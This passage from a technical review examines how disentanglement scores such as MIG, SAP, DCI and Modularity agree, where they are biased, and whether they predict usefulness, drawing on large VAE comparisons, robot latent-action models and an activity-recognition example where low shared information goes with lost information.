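Lower is better, but even a perfect code will not always get 0. If each test has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ and detects a real link with a probability of at least $\beta$, a perfect code's expected score is at most $\alpha$ times the number of zeros in $V$ plus $(1-\beta)$ times the number of ones. With six slices and six subskills, $V$ has 30 zeros and 6 ones, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.9$ the limit is $1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1$ disagreements. The limit assumes fresh samples for every test. When all the tests share one sample, Yao and colleagues recommend a correction for multiple testing.

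In the experiments by Joshi and colleagues, correlation between the factors did not affect T-MEX for a perfect code. But T-MEX gave no result for very small samples and needed a sample size of about 500 for trustworthy estimates. It also counts each leak as one disagreement, whether the leak is small or large.

T-MEX would also be hard to apply to the driver model, because it needs the true factors and behavioural measures are only proxies. In the toy model, $z_1 = (y_1 - 0.5\,y_2)/0.9$, so the steering slice depends on the gaze measure even when the steering measure is known. With enough data, the tests would link each slice to both measures. They would do the same for the code rotated by 45 degrees, so the clean code and this thoroughly mixed one would each get two disagreements.

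The easiest way to account for chance is to report a baseline. Joshi and colleagues recommend also scoring a random code with the same numbers of samples, dimensions and factors as the real one. For 95 drivers, six dimensions and six subskills, a random code would get an MCC of roughly 0.15. This baseline works for every score and needs no formula for the effect of chance.

A researcher can also score a deliberate mixture of the true factors to detect inflation from correlated factors, which a random code can't reveal. In the earlier example with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a correlation of 0.8, the mixture gets an MCC of 0.98, so a score of 0.97 for a trained model on the same data doesn't establish that the model separates the two factors.

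### From constructed codes to trained ones

A code built by hand can prove that a high score is possible without the property the score is supposed to measure, but it can't show how often this happens in practice. Training may rarely produce such codes, or it may produce faults that nobody has thought to test. Trained codes also tend to have several faults at once, such as noise and mixing in the same dimension, whereas these tests mostly vary one fault at a time. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied no trained encoders, and their cases also leave out categorical factors and stochastic encoders.

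Mahon and colleagues found that at least two of the constructed faults occur in trained models. In a variant of the β-VAE trained on images of coloured 3D shapes, one dimension had the most mutual information with both size and colour, so a score that chooses the best dimension for each factor separately would have assigned both factors to it. In an ordinary β-VAE trained on the same images, a neural network predicted the factors from the whole code with an accuracy of 99.8 per cent after adjusting for chance. Removing the dimension matched to a factor lowered the accuracy by only 8 percentage points on average, so the other dimensions still held most of the information about that factor.

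## Whether the scores agree on trained models and predict usefulness

To find out how often scores disagree in practice, Locatello and colleagues trained and scored more than 14,000 models in 2020. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on eight sets of images, with six strengths of each autoencoder's main penalty and 50 random seeds for every combination. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights. They then compared seven scores: Z-diff, Z-min variance, the Interventional Robustness Score (IRS), MIG, SAP, Modularity and DCI disentanglement.

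### How far the scores agree

The comparison used Spearman's rank correlation. If two scores rank $n$ models without ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of model $i$, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

Most of the scores correlated strongly on three of the four sets of simple drawings, but only mildly on the other image sets. Modularity was the main exception, and according to Carbonneau and colleagues it sometimes ranked models in roughly the opposite order to the rest. The IRS also agreed poorly with the others. Z-diff and Z-min agreed especially closely, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

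It is surprising that MIG is closer to DCI disentanglement than to SAP, because MIG and SAP both measure compactness, while DCI disentanglement measures modularity. Locatello and colleagues explained this by computing every score from the same association matrix. MIG, SAP and DCI completeness then always agreed closely, and DCI disentanglement agreed with them less. The published versions of MIG and SAP agree less because they start from different matrices. SAP's linear classifiers produce a long tail of small associations, which Locatello and colleagues suspect are mostly spurious.

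Changing the matrix while keeping the same reduction also changed the ranking of the models, by an amount that depended on the data. The rankings changed less with the MIG and SAP reductions than with those of DCI disentanglement and Modularity. The choice of matrix even affected which factors looked most entangled in a single model. For the model with the best DCI disentanglement on images of coloured 3D shapes, importances from boosted trees suggested object colour and size, while mutual information suggested viewing angle and wall colour.

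Modularity and compactness can therefore occur together in practice without being the same thing. In the models that Locatello and colleagues trained, codes with one dimension per factor, or with everything mixed, were more common than codes that spread one factor over several dimensions. Codes with one dimension per factor are good on both properties and mixed codes are bad on both, so scores for either property produce similar rankings. This agreement reflects what these autoencoders tend to learn. It doesn't carry over to the driver model, which is designed to give each subskill a slice of several numbers.

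The scores disagreed sharply even among these autoencoders. Two models of the 3D shapes looked about equally disentangled when Locatello and colleagues varied one dimension at a time and inspected the images. The first had a MIG of 0.66 and the second 0.33, but the second scored higher on DCI disentanglement, at 0.94 against 0.77.

### Choosing a model

Two scores can have a high rank correlation and still rank different models first. Suppose one score ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. The correlation is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$, but someone who wants only the best model would choose a different one depending on the score. Carbonneau and colleagues warn about this problem and encountered it in their own model selection experiments.

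Locatello and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to what a practitioner does. They drew a score, an image set and a seed at random, and found the combination of method and penalty strength that did best. They then trained nothing new, but looked up how that combination had done with another seed, and compared it with a randomly chosen model. The table shows how often the chosen combination did at least as well:

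| Score used for judging | Same images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| The score used for choosing | 81.9% | 59.6% |
| A different score | 62.1% | 52.7% |

Random choice would give about 50 per cent, so switching to another score on the same images removes most of the benefit of choosing carefully, and switching both the score and the images removes almost all of it.

The seed also strongly affects the scores. On average, the choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in a score, method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent came from the seed. On a set of car images, however, method and strength explained 97 per cent of the variance in the IRS, 13 per cent for SAP and 5 per cent for Z-diff. If a paper trains each method once and reports Z-diff on such images, the differences between its scores mostly reflect the seed.

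Some of the disagreement can also come from the scoring itself. Computing a score twice gave much the same ranking with 10,000 labelled examples, but the rankings were much less stable with 100, which is roughly the number of drivers in the racing study. Z-min and the IRS were the most stable with 100 examples.

### Agreement is not validity

Two scores can agree because both measure the intended property. They can also agree because they share an association matrix and its errors, because the models differ mainly in one respect that affects every score, such as the strength of a penalty, or because the collection contains no codes on which the scores would disagree. A rank correlation doesn't distinguish these cases. It also ignores the size of the differences between models, so two scores can correlate perfectly even when one of them gives every model a value near 1. Disagreement is hard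 to interpret as well, since a compactness score and a modularity score should disagree about some codes.

In *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022), Cao, Nai and colleagues applied the usual scores to codes with 1,000 dimensions instead of ten. Their main example was BYOL, which trains a network to give similar codes to altered copies of the same image. On the SmallNORB images, the scores agreed about the small autoencoders but not about BYOL, which scored high on Z-diff, Z-min and DCI disentanglement but low on MIG and SAP.

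Both groups of scores are biased when a representation has many dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, a runner-up will almost certainly come close to the best one, which shrinks the gap that MIG and SAP measure. Z-min is biased upwards, because it requires only one dimension that happens to vary least when a factor is fixed. Cao and colleagues found that an untrained 1,000-dimensional network with random weights got a Z-min score of 61.4 per cent on the simple drawings, close to many trained models.

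Their replacement, MED, applies the DCI disentanglement formula to a matrix of mutual information, which is nearly the same as one of the combinations Locatello and colleagues had tried. Scoring one BYOL model with MED took under 20 seconds, compared with more than 14 hours for DCI with boosted trees. On photographs of celebrities, no method scored above 5.8 out of 100, or above 7.9 when only the cleanest dimensions were counted. These scores are all near the bottom of the scale, so good agreement on computer-drawn images is little help here.

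### Early tests of usefulness

The way out of this circle is to check scores against something people want for its own sake. Early advocates of disentanglement hoped that it would let a later model learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers to recover the factors from each code, and computed

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{accuracy with 100 examples}}{\text{accuracy with 10,000 examples}}$$

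Higher disentanglement scores were not reliably associated with higher efficiency. The clearest exception was the dataset of coloured 3D shapes, where models with better MIG and DCI disentanglement learned faster when the classifier was a set of boosted trees.

The ratio is a poor measure of what a user wants. A code that gives 45 per cent accuracy with 100 examples and 50 per cent with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.90. One that gives 70 and 95 per cent has an efficiency of only 0.74, although it is more accurate with either number of examples. Locatello and colleagues noticed this problem in some models that had high efficiency only because they stayed inaccurate even with more examples.

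Scores other than Modularity correlated with plain accuracy on the simple drawings and to some degree on the 3D shapes, but hardly or not at all on the car images. These correlations are less evidence that separating the factors is useful than they appear to be, because the task was to predict the factors, which is what explicitness measures. A score that partly captures explicitness would correlate with accuracy even if separating the factors had no benefit.

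Tasks that depend on the factors being separate gave better results. In a 2019 study by van Steenkiste and colleagues, a model had to reason about how factors changed across a sequence of images. Locatello and colleagues cite this study as compelling evidence that disentangled codes reduce the number of examples needed. In another 2019 study, some of the researchers from the large comparison found that disentanglement could limit the effect of a sensitive attribute that nobody had labelled. The benefits were associated with particular scores, including DCI disentanglement and Z-min, and not with disentanglement in general.

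Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, also reported that codes learned with weak supervision were useful for abstract reasoning, fairness and what he calls strong generalisation. The thesis reports that labels for between 0.01 and 0.5 per cent of the data were enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven image sets. For the 737,280 simple drawings, that is about 74 to 3,700 labelled images. So the scores may be a practical way to select models, provided that the chosen score fits the task.

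### Robot actions

Robotics now offers a more demanding test, because a robot either completes a task or fails. A latent action model learns from video that has no record of the robot's commands. Its encoder turns two successive frames into a code for what changed, and its predictor uses the first frame and the code to predict the second frame. Developers then use the codes to pretrain a policy, the model that controls the robot.

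In *GDLAM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) divided this code into four slices, trained the slices to stay separate, and compared the result with five models that use a single block. The seven factors described the robot's action, with six numbers for the net movement of its hand and one for the final state of its gripper. The success rates below are percentages. The first two come from simulated benchmarks, and the third from eight desk tasks on a real robot with a separate policy for each task.

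| Model | Modularity | MIG | DCI | SIMPLER | LIBERO | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDLAM | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 66.7 | 94.4 | 53.1 |
| MVP-LAM | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 57.3 | 92.4 | – |
| DreamDojo | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 55.1 | 91.3 | 48.8 |
| LAPA | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.55 | – | – | 41.9 |
| UniVLA | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 41.1 | 85.8 | 47.5 |
| Moto | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.49 | – | – | 44.4 |

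All three scores rank the six models in the same order. In simulation, success follows that order, though only for four models. On the real robot, LAPA does better than UniVLA and Moto on every score but has the lowest success rate, slightly below the 43.1 per cent of a policy with no such pretraining. The rank correlation between the scores and real-robot success is 0.7, and a random order of five models would reach at least 0.7 about 12 per cent of the time.

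I would not give much weight to LAPA's failure either. Each real-robot average comes from 160 trials and has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. LAPA and UniVLA differ by only about one standard error, and GDLAM's lead over DreamDojo is even smaller.

The way the Modularity figures were computed also favours GDLAM. Yang and colleagues computed them for whole slices and treated each rival's code as one slice. A single slice that holds all seven factors equally well gets 0, however well its individual numbers separate them. Four slices that hold the same seven factors get 0.875 if each factor is in just one slice and no slice is empty.

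A bigger difficulty is that GDLAM's code also contains more information about the actions, so better robot control could come from either the disentanglement or the extra information. When Yang and colleagues cut the number of slices from four to one, DCI fell from 0.88 to 0.48 and the estimated information fell from 1.24 to 0.94 bits.

Two of Yang and colleagues' altered versions could help to settle whether separation is what helps a robot. Without the penalty that pushes slices in different directions, DCI fell to 0.61 while the information stayed at 1.21 bits, though another table in the paper shows a larger loss of information, from 1.22 to 1.14 bits. Without a safeguard that discourages the predictor from copying unchanged appearance from the current frame, DCI stayed at 0.82 but the information dropped to 1.06 bits. If separation is what helps, the second version should produce the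 better policy, but the paper gives no success rates for either.

### When low shared information means lost information

Some researchers score separation by how much information two slices of a code share, treating less as better. Hu and Chen (2026) show in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* how this can give a worse code a better score.

Their example is a model that should recognise activities regardless of who performs them. "Walking" covers both strolling and brisk walking, and one user hardly ever walks briskly. The kind of walk, $m$, is then correlated with the user, $a$, even among recordings that all carry the label "walking". If one slice $z_1$ fully determines the kind of walk and another slice $z_2$ fully determines the user, then

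$$I(z_1; z_2) \geq I(m; a)$$

The right-hand side is above zero, so a training method that forces the slices to share no information must remove some information from at least one of them. Information about the kind of walk is easily lost, but it helps distinguish a brisk walk from a run.

Hu and Chen tested this with coloured digits. The model had to classify each digit as odd or even, and the link between digit and colour was reversed between training and testing. Ordinary training, with no independence requirement, left shared information at 0.406 and reached 79.2 per cent accuracy. MMD, a method that encourages independence, reduced shared information to 0.160, the lowest of 11 methods. But its accuracy was 57.3 per cent, not far above guessing, and the error in predicting the factors from the code rose from 0.119 to 0.345.

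Hu and Chen's method, CoDID, sorts the examples of each class into clusters and requires independence only within each cluster. Its sharing score, 0.297, was higher than MMD's, but it had the lowest prediction error, 0.101, and the highest accuracy, 85.2 per cent.

Ranking all 11 methods by their published figures shows how well each measure predicts accuracy after the correlation reverses. A positive value means that a better result on the measure goes with higher accuracy:

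| Images | Less shared information | Lower prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | −0.68 | 0.96 |
| Coloured clothing | −0.46 | 0.98 |
| Dogs indoors and outdoors | 0.15 | 0.67 |

On the first two image sets, a researcher who chose the method with the least information shared between slices of the code would have done worse than one who chose at random. The strong results for prediction error are less impressive than they look, because predicting factors from a code is close to the task itself. But prediction error does detect a code whose slices are independent because it has discarded information. For example, a code that records nothing shares no information between its slices, and only the prediction error would reveal the problem.
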